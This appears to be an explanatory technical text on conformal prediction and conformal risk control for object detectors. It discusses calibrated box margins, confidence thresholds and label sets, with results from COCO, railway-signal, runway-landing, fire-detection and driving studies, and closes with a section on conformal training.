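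The theorem bounds the expected location loss by α_loc and the expected label loss by α_cls. Each of these budgets has to be at least α_cnf + 1/(n + 1), to leave room for images on which the first step has already failed. A joint bound follows from the fact that the larger of two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum:

E[max(L_loc, L_cls)] ≤ α_loc + α_cls.

The engineer has to choose the split between the two budgets before looking at the calibration data. This total does not include the confidence budget, which the engineer has to add for the joint statement to cover the number of boxes too.

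One of the theorem's conditions, that the loss never rises as the threshold is lowered, fails in practice. Lowering the threshold adds boxes, so an object may be matched to a different box. If the new box has a better label but a worse position, the location loss rises. Andéol and colleagues replace such a loss with a close upper bound that never rises as the threshold is lowered. The theorem then holds, but the margins get wider.

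### The COCO benchmark

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, using half for calibration and half for testing. For the detector DETR, they set α_cnf to 0.02 and the other two budgets to 0.05, for a total of 0.1. The reported joint loss on the test images was between 0.083 and 0.100.

The detector had to keep an average of 26.4 boxes per image to meet the confidence budget under the stricter count, and 18.9 under the share-based one. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so most of these boxes are duplicates, false alarms or detections of unlabelled objects.

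The best margins and the best label sets were small, but they came from different pairing rules. The table gives the best results for each rule at a total error of 0.1. Stretch here is the square root of the area ratio.

| Pairing rule | Stretch | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
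| Generalised IoU, a standard overlap measure | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Pairing by label alone can match a chair with a more clearly recognised chair on the other side of the room, and the margin then has to be large enough to cover the distance between them. A stretch of 15.2 multiplies the area of the box by about 230. Pairing by position can match an object with a box that belongs to a different kind of object, and the label set then has to be very large to include the right label. The mixture is a compromise, but nearly nine labels per box would be awkward for a system that has to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

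The stretch of 1.06 also depends on a lenient location loss, the average share of an object's area that lies outside its box. When an object counted as covered only if it lay entirely inside its box, the best stretch was 1.58, which makes the box's area about 2.5 times the original. Many other combinations of settings satisfied the theorem with boxes as large as the image.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran four of the original paper's configurations with the detector YOLOv8x. They found nearly the same number of boxes per image as the original and joint losses between 0.083 and 0.100. Their margins were much smaller, probably because the original code rescales that detector's boxes incorrectly.

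### Counting boxes is not finding objects

The confidence losses in the benchmark compare the number of predicted boxes with the number of real objects and ignore where the boxes are. Suppose a street scene contains three pedestrians, and the detector outputs two boxes on the same pedestrian and one on a tree. Both counts are three, so the loss is 0, even though two pedestrians have no box. A detector with many false alarms can pass this test at a high threshold.

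The margin step does check positions. It pairs each of the two missed pedestrians with one of the three boxes, and the location loss counts each one as a failure unless the corrected box contains that pedestrian. The location guarantee therefore covers all objects, including missed ones, but it can hold simply because the margins are very wide. It also ensures only that each object lies inside some box, not that it has its own. A vehicle that steers around every box would still avoid a pedestrian who shares one, but a system that tracks people individually would miss the second person.

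Andéol and colleagues give alternative confidence losses in an appendix, including one that requires a box within a set distance of each object. They generally did not test these losses, because with their detectors and images the most confident boxes were usually close to real objects. The lung study's loss already requires a box on the nodule. Taylor and colleagues go further and count a road user as found only if a box of a matching class overlaps it enough. Calibrating with such a loss limits missed objects directly but requires a lower threshold.

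### When no setting meets the budget

Lowering the threshold to 0 and widening the margin to the edge of the image cannot create a box where the network proposed none. The sequential theorem therefore assumes that every image with objects has at least one box at the lowest threshold. One box suffices because a wide enough margin can expand it to cover the whole image. If the pairing rule does not let objects share boxes, the image needs at least as many boxes as objects.

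The second railway study, which Andéol and colleagues released in April 2023, shows what happens when an image has no box. The team collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines and compared the detectors YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 and used conformal risk control to set only the margin added to each box. The loss was the share of an image's signals that the enlarged boxes did not fully cover, where any box could cover any signal, and the budget for this loss was 0.1.

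For YOLOv5m and DETR as originally trained, no margin met the budget. When a detector outputs no box on an image that contains a signal, the loss is 1 whatever the margin. With 1,914 calibration images, the budget allows a total loss of at most 190.5, so each of these two detectors must have output no box on at least 191 images that contained signals. DiffusionDet, the most accurate of the three, met the budget with a stretch of 2.49 when the margins were proportional to box size.

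The detectors had ranked differently when Andéol and colleagues calibrated margins on matched boxes only. YOLOv5m then needed the smallest margins, with a stretch of 1.35 against DiffusionDet's 1.53, which they attribute to it outputting few boxes but placing them precisely. The signals it missed did not affect that comparison, but they made the second guarantee impossible.

After further training on railway images, both YOLOv5m and DETR could meet the budget in calibration. YOLOv5m needed a stretch of about 13, which multiplies the area of a box by about 170. DETR needed 2.75 with proportional margins, and its loss on the test images was 0.12, above the target of 0.1.

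At a threshold of 0.3, then, two of the three original detectors could not meet the budget. A lower threshold might have left a box on enough of the images, which is why the team's later sequential method calibrates the threshold. But when Taylor and colleagues ran YOLOv8x on images of road traffic and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects still had no matching box. At any higher threshold, the average loss would be at least as large as that share. More calibration images do not lower this minimum, because they only shrink the correction for sample size. If the budget is below the minimum, the engineer has to accept a larger budget or get a better detector.

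An alarm system can keep its guarantee even when the detector misses an object, because it can always sound the alarm. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, calibrated two small detectors to decide whether to raise an alarm for each image. Some images of distant fires and faint smoke had no box even at a score of 0.001. If such images made up more than the permitted share of misses, the calibration rule would set the threshold to 0. Every image would then raise the alarm, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the alarm useless.

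### The price in false alarms

None of these guarantees limits false alarms. Andéol and colleagues note this for the sequential method, and their attempts to include precision generally failed. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, depending on whether the next box is correct. Conformal risk control would therefore need an upper bound on the loss that never rises as the threshold falls, and for precision that bound is usually too high to meet any useful risk level.

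The number of false alarms therefore depends on the detector, the data and the allowed miss rate. In the lung study, it ranged from 2.25 to 118 per scan at the same target. Taylor and colleagues allowed their detector to miss 20% of objects and set a separate threshold for each kind of weather and time of day. The detector produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, with the highest numbers at night.

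Sandireddy measured how false alarms increase as the allowed miss rate falls. When up to 5% of fire and smoke images could be missed, the detectors raised a false alarm on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and on how the system combined the boxes into one score. When the limit was 1%, they raised a false alarm on 6.7% to 21.9% of those images. The last few fires to be caught are the ones the detector scores lowest, and a threshold low enough to catch them also flags fog, clouds and warm lamps.

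Taylor and colleagues propose that the user first choose r, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. A separate model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. On average, keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms, and dropping it adds p misses, equivalent to rp false alarms. Keeping it is therefore better if p is at least 1/(1 + r), which is 25% for r = 3. This rule alone gives no guarantee on missed objects, but Taylor and colleagues plan to restore one by applying conformal risk control to r.

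### Guarantees for one calibration set

Like split conformal prediction, conformal risk control gives a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. In Sandireddy's experiments, the share of fires detected had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across random splits.

High-probability methods make a stronger statement about the one calibration set. The user chooses a second number δ, such as 0.1, and the method selects a setting for which

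P(long-run loss ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. At most one team in ten would then end up with a setting that exceeds the budget in the long run. Computer scientists call this kind of statement *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

One way to obtain a high-probability guarantee is to add a safety allowance to the average calibration loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 2,500 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.021, so a budget of 0.1 requires an average calibration loss of at most 0.079, compared with just under 0.1 for conformal risk control. With the 49 scans of the lung study, the allowance is 0.153, which exceeds the whole budget, so even a threshold that missed nothing would fail. Tighter inequalities reduce the allowance but do not remove it. Hulsman and colleagues chose conformal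 risk control partly because it needs fewer well-labelled scans, which are scarce. The high-probability methods also assume independent draws from one distribution, which is a stricter assumption than exchangeability.

*Learn then Test*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021, gives a high-probability guarantee even when the loss can rise. For each candidate setting, the engineer uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the long-run loss exceeds the budget, and may use any setting for which the test rejects that hypothesis. A correction for the number of tests keeps the chance of approving any setting that exceeds the budget below δ.

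Because the loss may go up and down, the engineer can also set a budget for precision and accept only settings that pass both tests. Andéol and colleagues cite a study on counting ovarian follicles in medical images that controlled precision and recall together. If no setting passes, the engineer learns before deployment that the detector cannot be shown to meet both budgets with the available data.

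*Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents a PAC method built for detectors. It uses Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions, decides whether each contains an object, and then places the box. The method calibrates these three stages separately and combines the results into one guarantee, so an object lost at an early stage counts as an error. In the second railway study, Andéol and colleagues note that this method produces more and larger boxes. They chose conformal prediction instead, partly because the three-stage method cannot be applied unchanged to detectors such as YOLO and DETR, which have no separate proposal stage.

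## How does detector quality show once coverage is fixed?

Calibration gives every detector nearly the same coverage, so differences in quality appear in the size of the corrected output. A weaker detector needs wider margins to contain the objects, more boxes per image to find them, or longer lists of labels to include the right one.

Timans and colleagues compared four detectors on COCO in this way, with a target coverage of 90%. The width is the average distance between an edge's inner and outer limits.

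| Detector | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 88% | 61.7 pixels |
| Faster R-CNN | 88% | 55.5 pixels |
| DETR | 88% | 45.3 pixels |
| Sparse R-CNN | 89% | 41.9 pixels |

Timans and colleagues note that better detectors have narrower intervals. Comparing widths makes sense only when coverage is equal. The team also tested two popular uncertainty estimates without a conformal correction. An ensemble of five Faster R-CNN detectors gave intervals only 12.3 pixels wide, but these contained the true box in only 21% of cases. GaussianYOLO, which predicts a spread for each coordinate, gave intervals 7.0 pixels wide that contained the true box in only 8% of cases.

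In the two-step method, shorter label lists also give tighter boxes, as Ries and colleagues point out, because each box edge gets the largest margin of any class on the list. A detector that places its boxes precisely but confuses cars with trucks can therefore still end up with wide boxes.

### DETR and YOLOv8 on COCO

Andéol and colleagues ran their sequential method on YOLOv8 as well as DETR. The table gives their results for a total error of 0.2, split equally between location and labels. The location loss is the lenient area-based one, and stretch is again the square root of the area ratio.

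| | DETR | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes per image | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Stretch, pairing by position | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Labels per box, pairing by position | 24.4 | 25.5 |
| Stretch, mixed pairing | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Labels per box, mixed pairing | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The joint loss on the test images was about 0.18 in all four runs, so both detectors met the coverage guarantee equally well. DETR needed almost no margin to meet it. YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes, but when boxes were paired by position, each one grew to about 6.6 times its original area.

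With mixed pairing, the lists average fewer than one label because some are empty. When the true label may be absent for 10% of objects, the probability cut-off for including a label can be higher than the probability of every label for a doubtful box. An average of 0.56 means at least 44% of YOLOv8's boxes in a typical image had no label. Many of these may be false alarms, which the label guarantee does not cover, but a system can do little with an unlabelled box. Ries and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the most probable label to any empty list.

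The gap in stretch may not reflect the quality of YOLOv8, because the rerun by Taylor and colleagues suggests that the benchmark's code probably rescales its boxes incorrectly. If so, calibration kept the loss within its limit even though the boxes were in the wrong place, and only the stretch indicated the software fault.

### Runway detection for landing aircraft

In the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues studied, the runway detector's box determines the crop in which a second stage searches for the runway's corners. A third stage calculates the aircraft's position from the corners' positions in the image and in the real world.

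The second stage cannot find a corner that lies outside the crop, but a crop that is too large also makes it less accurate. Zouzou and colleagues attribute this to interpolation, the calculation of new pixel values when software resizes an image. Suppose the second stage takes images 256 pixels wide. If the crop is 200 pixels wide, an error of one pixel in the resized image corresponds to 0.8 pixels in the original. If the software has to shrink a crop 800 pixels wide, the same error corresponds to 3.1 pixels.

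The team fine-tuned the small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a dataset of runways seen during approach and landing. They used another 2,886 synthetic images for validation and 2,315 images, some of them real, for testing. Each image has one labelled runway.

On the test images, the two detectors reached a mean average precision of 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100. Zouzou and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, *conformal average precision*, which counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the runway enough and contains all of it. The scores fell to 0.77 and 1.31. Finally, the team calibrated a margin for each edge, with a coverage target of 70%, and scored the corrected boxes.

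| Detector and margin | Average precision | Conformal average precision | Coverage | Average margin | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | 96.9 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 92.7 | 56.9 | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 96.2 | 55.8 | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 |
| YOLOv6, none | 98.1 | 1.31 | – | – | – |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 95.1 | 55.8 | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 |
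| YOLOv6, proportional | 96.7 | 52.7 | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 |

For the landing system, this is a clear improvement with modest drawbacks. A stretch of 1.13 makes the crop about 13% wider and taller, so a second stage with a fixed input size would receive the runway at about 12% lower resolution. Ordinary average precision drops slightly because a few enlarged boxes no longer overlap the runway enough. But the corrected boxes still cut off part of the runway in about a quarter of cases, far more often than would be acceptable in aviation.

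Conformal average precision is less useful for comparing the corrected detectors. Suppose a detector outputs one box per image, a share c of the boxes contain the whole runway, and the confidence score is unrelated to which ones do. Precision is then c at every threshold and recall rises to c, so average precision is c × c. The four coverage figures in the table give 59, 58, 57 and 55, close to the measured scores and in the same order. The score after correction therefore mostly reflects coverage, which the user sets through α. YOLOv6 with proportional margins scores lowest partly because its coverage is closest to the 70% target. It also has the smallest stretch.

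The measure limits box size only loosely. A box that contains the whole runway passes an IoU threshold of 0.5 if its area is at most twice that of the true box.

Applying the same formula in reverse to the uncorrected detectors' scores of 0.77 and 1.31 gives estimates of about 9% and 11% for the share of their boxes that contained the whole runway. The first railway study found a similar share for signals, 10.6%, although its detector had not been trained on railway images and these two had been trained on thousands of runway images.

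The margins are a better basis for choosing between the detectors. On the test images, YOLOv6 had higher average precision and needed smaller margins, whether fixed or proportional. A developer who relied on the synthetic validation images would probably have chosen YOLOv5, whose average precision there, averaged over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95, was 97.1 against 94.1 for YOLOv6. But YOLOv6 also needs almost three times as much computation per image, so the developer would have to decide whether a margin about two pixels smaller justifies it.

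### Why average precision does not predict the margin

Average precision summarises how a detector does across all its boxes, while the margin depends on just one of its largest errors. In an invented example, two detectors draw boxes around the same 19 objects, each 100 pixels wide. Every box is correct except for its left edge, which lies too far in. With α = 0.1, each detector's margin for that edge is its 18th smallest error.

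| | Steady detector | Erratic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in pixels | 4 (six times), 5 (seven times), 6 (six times) | 2 (fourteen times), 3, 4, 10, 20, 30 |
| Mean error | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Mean IoU | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 6 pixels | 20 pixels |

Every box passes an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the detectors have the same average precision at that threshold if their false alarms and confidence scores also match. The erratic detector is more accurate on most objects, yet it needs more than three times the margin. Making its 14 best boxes perfect would raise its mean IoU to about 0.96 but leave the margin at 20 pixels. To shrink the margin, a developer has to reduce the rare large errors, which some training methods target directly.

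A detector with higher average precision can need larger corrected boxes. Andéol and colleagues describe this in an appendix to the COCO benchmark, using one hypothetical detector that always draws its boxes too small and another that draws larger boxes but misplaces them at random. Suppose the object is 100 × 100 pixels. The first detector always draws a centred 80 × 80 box, with an IoU of 0.64. The second always draws a box of the right size but shifts it 10 pixels left, right, up or down, with an IoU of 0.82. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, only the second detector's boxes count as correct detections. Both detectors need a margin of 10 pixels on every side. The first detector's corrected box then fits the object exactly, while the second's measures 120 × 120 and covers 44% more area. Consistent errors can be corrected with less excess area because the same margin suits every box.

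In the second railway study, YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins on matched boxes, but Andéol and colleagues measured its average precision at 0.23, compared with 0.29 for DETR and 0.45 for DiffusionDet. None of these detectors was trained further. DETR needed the largest margins, with a stretch of 1.81, but this figure is probably too high for a fair comparison because DETR's boxes covered 99% of the detected signals in the test, compared with 92% to 93% for the others.

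Results for the four detectors of Timans and colleagues suggest that average precision is still somewhat informative about margins. A developer can use it to shortlist detectors, but has to calibrate them to find out which one gives the smallest output.

Average precision has another weakness for safety, which is that it gives every object the same weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, instead weight each object by the danger it poses to the vehicle. They compute three scores between 0 and 1, based on how near the object is, how closely it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction, and how soon. Each score falls to zero at a limit that the user sets. They combine the scores as

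κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_closest approach)(1 − κ_time).

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compute precision and recall with weights instead of simple counts. An object with scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.9. A car driving away at high speed gets a low weight unless it is still close.

Nine detectors were ranked by how well they found cars in nuScenes, a driving dataset, under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When the predicted centre had to lie within half a metre of the true one, the weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations. When the predicted centre could be up to four metres away, the rankings differed in 1,425. The detector with the highest average precision lost first place in some of these combinations.

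Coverage also counts a distant parked car as much as one on a collision course, so Ceccarelli and Montecchi's concern applies to it, although they did not use conformal prediction. Conformal risk control accepts any bounded loss, so an engineer could use the share of the total object weight in an image that the detector misses, instead of the share of objects.

### Inconsistent labels

Calibration treats the labels as the truth, so any disagreement between detector and label counts as the detector's error, even when the label is wrong. Andéol and colleagues found many inconsistencies in COCO's labels. Annotators sometimes gave each book on a shelf its own box and sometimes drew one box around the whole row. In one image, they labelled a statue as a person. For some groups of objects, they drew a box around each object and another around the whole group.

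If the label is a box around a row of books and the detector has marked each book, even the nearest predicted box needs a large margin to contain the label. The effect on the calibrated margin depends on how common such labels are. Suppose an engineer calibrates one edge on 99 objects at α = 0.1, using the 90th smallest error. The detector is within 5 pixels on every object with a sensible label and off by 100 pixels on every object with a bad one. The margin is then at most 5 pixels with up to nine bad labels, but 100 pixels with ten. If the engineer calibrates four edges separately, the margin for each is the 98th smallest error, so two bad labels are enough to raise it to 100 pixels.

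Inconsistent labels therefore do the most damage at the strict error levels that safety applications need. Andéol and colleagues expect that lower error levels on COCO would require either large margins or detectors that learn the annotators' habits. Some detectors already learn these habits. In one image of two zebras, the detector marked each animal correctly and added a third box around both, probably because it had seen such group boxes in training. Comparing detectors on these labels partly rewards them for copying the annotators.

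A pairing rule with a minimum IoU would hide much of the problem, since it would drop the row of books from the calibration set and count it as a missed object. It is better to check the calibration cases with the largest errors for faulty labels. The developer then has to write a labelling rule and apply it to every image. Correcting only the labels that make the detector look bad would produce a margin that is too small for new images, where the same disagreements will occur.

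### Comparing figures from different papers

Papers measure the size of the output in different ways, at different error levels and on objects of different sizes.

| Study | What the figure measures | Error level | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First railway study | Area ratio | 0.1, detected signals | 2.26 to 2.86 |
| Second railway study, Andéol and colleagues | Square root of area ratio | 0.1, detected signals | 1.35 to 1.96 without fine-tuning |
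| Runway study, Zouzou and colleagues | Square root of area ratio | 0.3 | 1.11 to 1.16 |
| Timans and colleagues | Width between inner and outer limits | 0.1, detected objects | 41.9 to 61.7 pixels |

The text of the second railway study describes stretch as a ratio of areas, but the formula takes the square root of that ratio, so a reader who skips the formula will misjudge the figures. On the square-root scale, the first study's 2.86 becomes at most about 1.7.

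Differences in error level and object size make it unfair to compare the railway detectors' figures directly with the much better runway ones. With four separate margins, an error level of 0.3 sets each margin near the 92.5th percentile of the errors, and an error level of 0.1 sets it near the 97.5th. The first railway study's fixed margins were about 5 to 7 pixels, slightly smaller on average than the 7.0 pixels of the best runway version. They enlarged the boxes proportionally far more because signals are small, while the corrected runway boxes measured roughly 190 pixels across.

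Two measures can rank the same detector's margins differently. In the runway study, YOLOv5's proportional margins were larger in pixels than its fixed ones (12.2 against 8.8), but their stretch was smaller (1.13 against 1.16), because proportional margins add most of their pixels to boxes that are already large. Stretch is more relevant for a landing system with a fixed input size, but a measure in metres on the road would be more useful for a vehicle that needs a clear gap.

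The type of guarantee can matter more than the detector. In the second railway study, DiffusionDet with proportional margins needed a stretch of 9.69 to cover at least three-quarters of the signals in 90% of images. It needed 2.49 to keep the average share of signals not fully covered to at most 10%, and 1.57 to keep the average share of signal area left uncovered to the same limit.

A method can also achieve a smaller average interval width by covering some objects poorly, so comparing average widths alone can favor the worse method. On BDD100k, Timans and colleagues scaled each margin by the disagreement within an ensemble of detectors. This made the intervals slightly wider on average than fixed margins did, but it improved coverage of large objects, which the fixed margins had often failed to contain.

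To compare candidates fairly, the developer also has to calibrate them all on the same images at the same error level, and count missed objects as failures. The chosen detector then needs a fresh calibration set. The candidate with the smallest margin may have come out ahead partly because the images happened to be easy for it, and if the developer keeps that margin, coverage in operation can fall below the target.

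## Can training and fine-tuning make the guarantee more useful?

Calibration sets a confidence threshold, a margin for each box edge and sometimes a cut-off for labels. It doesn't change where the network places its boxes or which ones it scores highest. If the network outputs no box near a pedestrian, or scores a tree above a cyclist, the developer has to change the network to fix this.

Training can raise recall, so that the guarantee covers more objects or a limit on missed objects can be met. It can also reduce the rare large errors that determine the margins. A network can also learn to estimate how uncertain each of its boxes is, which lets the engineer use wide margins only where they are needed.

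Fine-tuning means training an existing detector further on images from its intended use. In the second railway study, no margin met the budget for YOLOv5m or DETR before fine-tuning. Afterward, both could meet it, although YOLOv5m still needed enormous boxes. Fine-tuning helps less with containment, since even the detectors trained on runway images usually cut off part of the runway before correction.

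### Margins that follow the detector's own uncertainty

A fixed margin adds the same number of pixels for a pedestrian in clear view as for one half hidden behind a van. Scaled margins instead vary with σ(x), an estimate of the likely error on each box. For every matched box in the calibration set, the engineer divides the size of the edge's error by σ(x). The ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these ratios is q, and the margin at run time is q × σ(x). The rank argument applies to these ratios as it does to pixel errors, so the guarantee holds even if σ(x) is a poor estimate, provided the developer fixed it before calibration.

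In an invented example, half of the pedestrians are in clear view, and the detector's left-edge errors on them are spread evenly from 0 to 5 pixels. The other half are partly hidden, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 20 pixels. A good σ(x) is then 2.5 pixels for the first group and 10 for the second. The results below assume α = 0.1 and a large calibration set.

| Margin | Clear view | Partly hidden | Average margin | Coverage, clear view | Coverage, partly hidden |
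|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 100% | 80% |
| Scaled, good estimates | 4.5 pixels | 18 pixels | 11.25 pixels | 90% | 90% |
| Scaled, estimates swapped | 64 pixels | 16 pixels | 40 pixels | 100% | 80% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row. Good estimates reduce the average margin by 30% and even out coverage between the groups, while bad estimates make the margins far worse than fixed margins. Only the relative sizes of the estimates matter. If every σ(x) doubled, all the ratios would halve, so q would halve too and the margins would stay the same.

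Timans and colleagues obtained σ(x) from the disagreement within an ensemble, which means running several detectors on every image. Ries and colleagues trained a single detector to output it, using a method called loss attenuation. For an edge with true position y, predicted position μ and predicted spread σ, the training loss is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. The error is unknown at run time, so the network has to predict its size from the image. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which these estimates correlated with occlusion, distance and poor image quality.

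Timans and colleagues also tried training extra outputs that give lower and upper limits for each edge. Calibration then moves both limits by the same number of pixels, but the width of the interval still varies from box to box.

### A weaker detector with a valid guarantee

Ries and colleagues trained one detector on the driving dataset KITTI and another on BDD100k. They also ran the BDD100k detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They set α = 0.1 for each edge without dividing it by four, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box is only 60%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits, with 80% of the boxes for calibration and 20% for testing. IoU here is the overlap between the corrected box and the true one.

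| Margin | KITTI coverage | KITTI IoU | BDD100k coverage | BDD100k IoU | CODA coverage | CODA IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.75 | 75.0% | 0.74 | 43.2% | 0.72 | 44.8% |
| Scaled by raw σ(x) | 0.72 | 80.4% | 0.72 | 46.2% | 0.70 | 50.6% |
| Scaled by adjusted σ(x) | 0.71 | 80.3% | 0.71 | 46.8% | 0.69 | 51.1% |

For the last row, Ries and colleagues first corrected σ(x) for each edge and class with a curve fitted to actual errors. The correction changed IoU by less than one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from the uncorrected estimates.

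Scaling the margins lowered coverage by two to four points, though coverage stayed well above 60%. Some of the gain in IoU may therefore come from covering fewer objects. A KITTI experiment that combined margins with label sets and used α = 0.05 per edge gives a fairer comparison. Fixed and scaled margins both covered 88% of objects, but IoU was 59.0% with fixed margins and 70.2% with scaled ones.

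The CODA results separate a weakened detector from a broken guarantee. The detector had trained on BDD100k, so its training images differed from its test images. But Ries and colleagues apparently split each dataset at random, which means that the calibration and test boxes both came from CODA and were exchangeable. Coverage accordingly stayed above the guaranteed level. (The paper's section on limitations describes CODA as a case of violated exchangeability, which fits the difference between training and test data but not the random split.)

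Calibration was less useful on CODA in another way. Among objects that the original box overlapped poorly, the share fully contained by the corrected box was noticeably lower on CODA than on the other two datasets. Ries and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction "cannot fully compensate for degraded base detector performance". The study has no detector trained on CODA, so some of the difference may come from CODA's scenes being harder for any detector.

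### Putting calibration inside the training loss

A scaled margin can still be wide if the detector makes large errors. The usual training loss takes no account of how large the output will be after calibration. *Conformal training* adds this size to the loss. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, developed it for classifiers, whose calibrated output is a set of labels. Training proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of examples after each of which the software updates the network's weights. Their method does the following with each mini-batch:

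1. Split it at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half as a small calibration set to find the cut-off for including a label.
3. Apply the cut-off to the second half and measure the average size of the label sets.
4. Adjust the weights to make the sets smaller.

The last step needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but a label's membership in a set switches abruptly between 0 and 1. Stutz and colleagues replace it with

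1 / (1 + exp(−(s − τ)/T)),

where s is the label's score, τ is the cut-off and T controls how gradual the change is. A label far above the cut-off counts as nearly 1 and one far below as nearly 0. They also use a smooth form of sorting to find the cut-off. The loss for one example is max(0, total membership − 1), so a set with a single label costs nothing.

These approximations give no exact guarantee. After training, Stutz and colleagues discard the cut-offs and calibrate the finished network on held-out data in the ordinary way, which restores the guarantee.

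They tested the method with two ways of building label sets. The simple cut-off includes every label whose probability is high enough. The cumulative method adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. The table shows the average number of labels per set at 99% target coverage, on images of handwritten characters (MNIST and EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR).

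| Dataset | Simple cut-off, ordinary training | Simple cut-off, conformal training | Cumulative, ordinary training | Cumulative, conformal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Conformal training made the sets smaller in every case, but with the simple cut-off the reduction ranged from 1.8% to 18.5%. On CIFAR-100, switching from the cumulative method to the simple cut-off shrank the sets more than conformal training did, and it required no training. A developer should therefore try a better score first. Stutz and colleagues think the gains on CIFAR were small because they trained only a final layer on top of fixed image features. Fine-tuning only the last layers of a detector might give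 similarly small gains.

A network can produce smaller sets without its top label becoming more accurate. Networks trained from scratch with this method produced smaller sets, even though their top labels were sometimes 2% to 6% less accurate.

The method also needs large mini-batches. On MNIST, training failed to converge with batches of 100, which leave 50 examples for calibration. At α = 0.01, ordinary split conformal prediction needs at least 99 examples before it can exclude any label.

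Later methods deal with this weakness in different ways. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the cut-off during training instead of re-estimating it from each small batch, and reports sets 20.46% smaller than those of the best earlier method. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) avoids the smooth approximation. It weights each training example by how far down the network ranks the true label, and its sets are 21.38% smaller on average than those of existing methods. The two figures come from different comparisons, so they do not show which method is better. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) keeps the basic combination of a classification loss and a penalty on sets above a target size. *C-Adapter* (2024) adapts an already trained classifier to produce smaller sets.

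### From label sets to missed objects

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to conformal risk control and tested it on colonoscopy images. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and a threshold turns these probabilities into a marked region. The controlled loss is the share of polyp pixels that falls outside this region. The model is trained to reduce false positives at whatever threshold keeps this loss within its budget.

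That threshold depends on the model's weights. In the calibration half of a mini-batch, it equals the predicted probability of one particular polyp pixel, because any higher threshold would miss that pixel and exceed the budget. Ordinary training gives this pixel no special emphasis, but this training raises its probability, which allows a higher threshold and removes false positives elsewhere.

Yeh and colleagues started from PraNet, a pretrained model, and compared three approaches at miss budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%: calibration alone, ordinary fine-tuning followed by calibration, and conformal risk training followed by calibration on fresh data. All three met the budgets on average. But without conformal risk training, the false-positive rate was as high as 80% at the 1% budget, even with ordinary fine-tuning. Conformal risk training reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending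 on the budget.

The method can also limit the average loss over the worst cases, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk*. Suppose one model misses 5% of the polyp pixels in every image, while another misses all of them in 5% of images and none in the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.05. Over the worst tenth of images, the first model's average loss is still 0.05, but the second's is 0.5, so a limit on this measure would distinguish the two models. Yeh and colleagues tested this version on trading decisions for battery storage, not on images.

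Polyp segmentation is the closest of these tests to object detection. Nearly all published conformal training concerns classifiers, and work that trains an object detector through a conformal loss is very scarce, if it exists at all. Calibration after training is still the norm. *TriCCOT* (2026) describes a system for detecting objects in space, in which one component proposes boxes and another classifies the image inside each box. Before the image is cropped for classification, the system adjusts each edge of the box by a separately calibrated correction, so that the crop is less likely to cut off part of the object.

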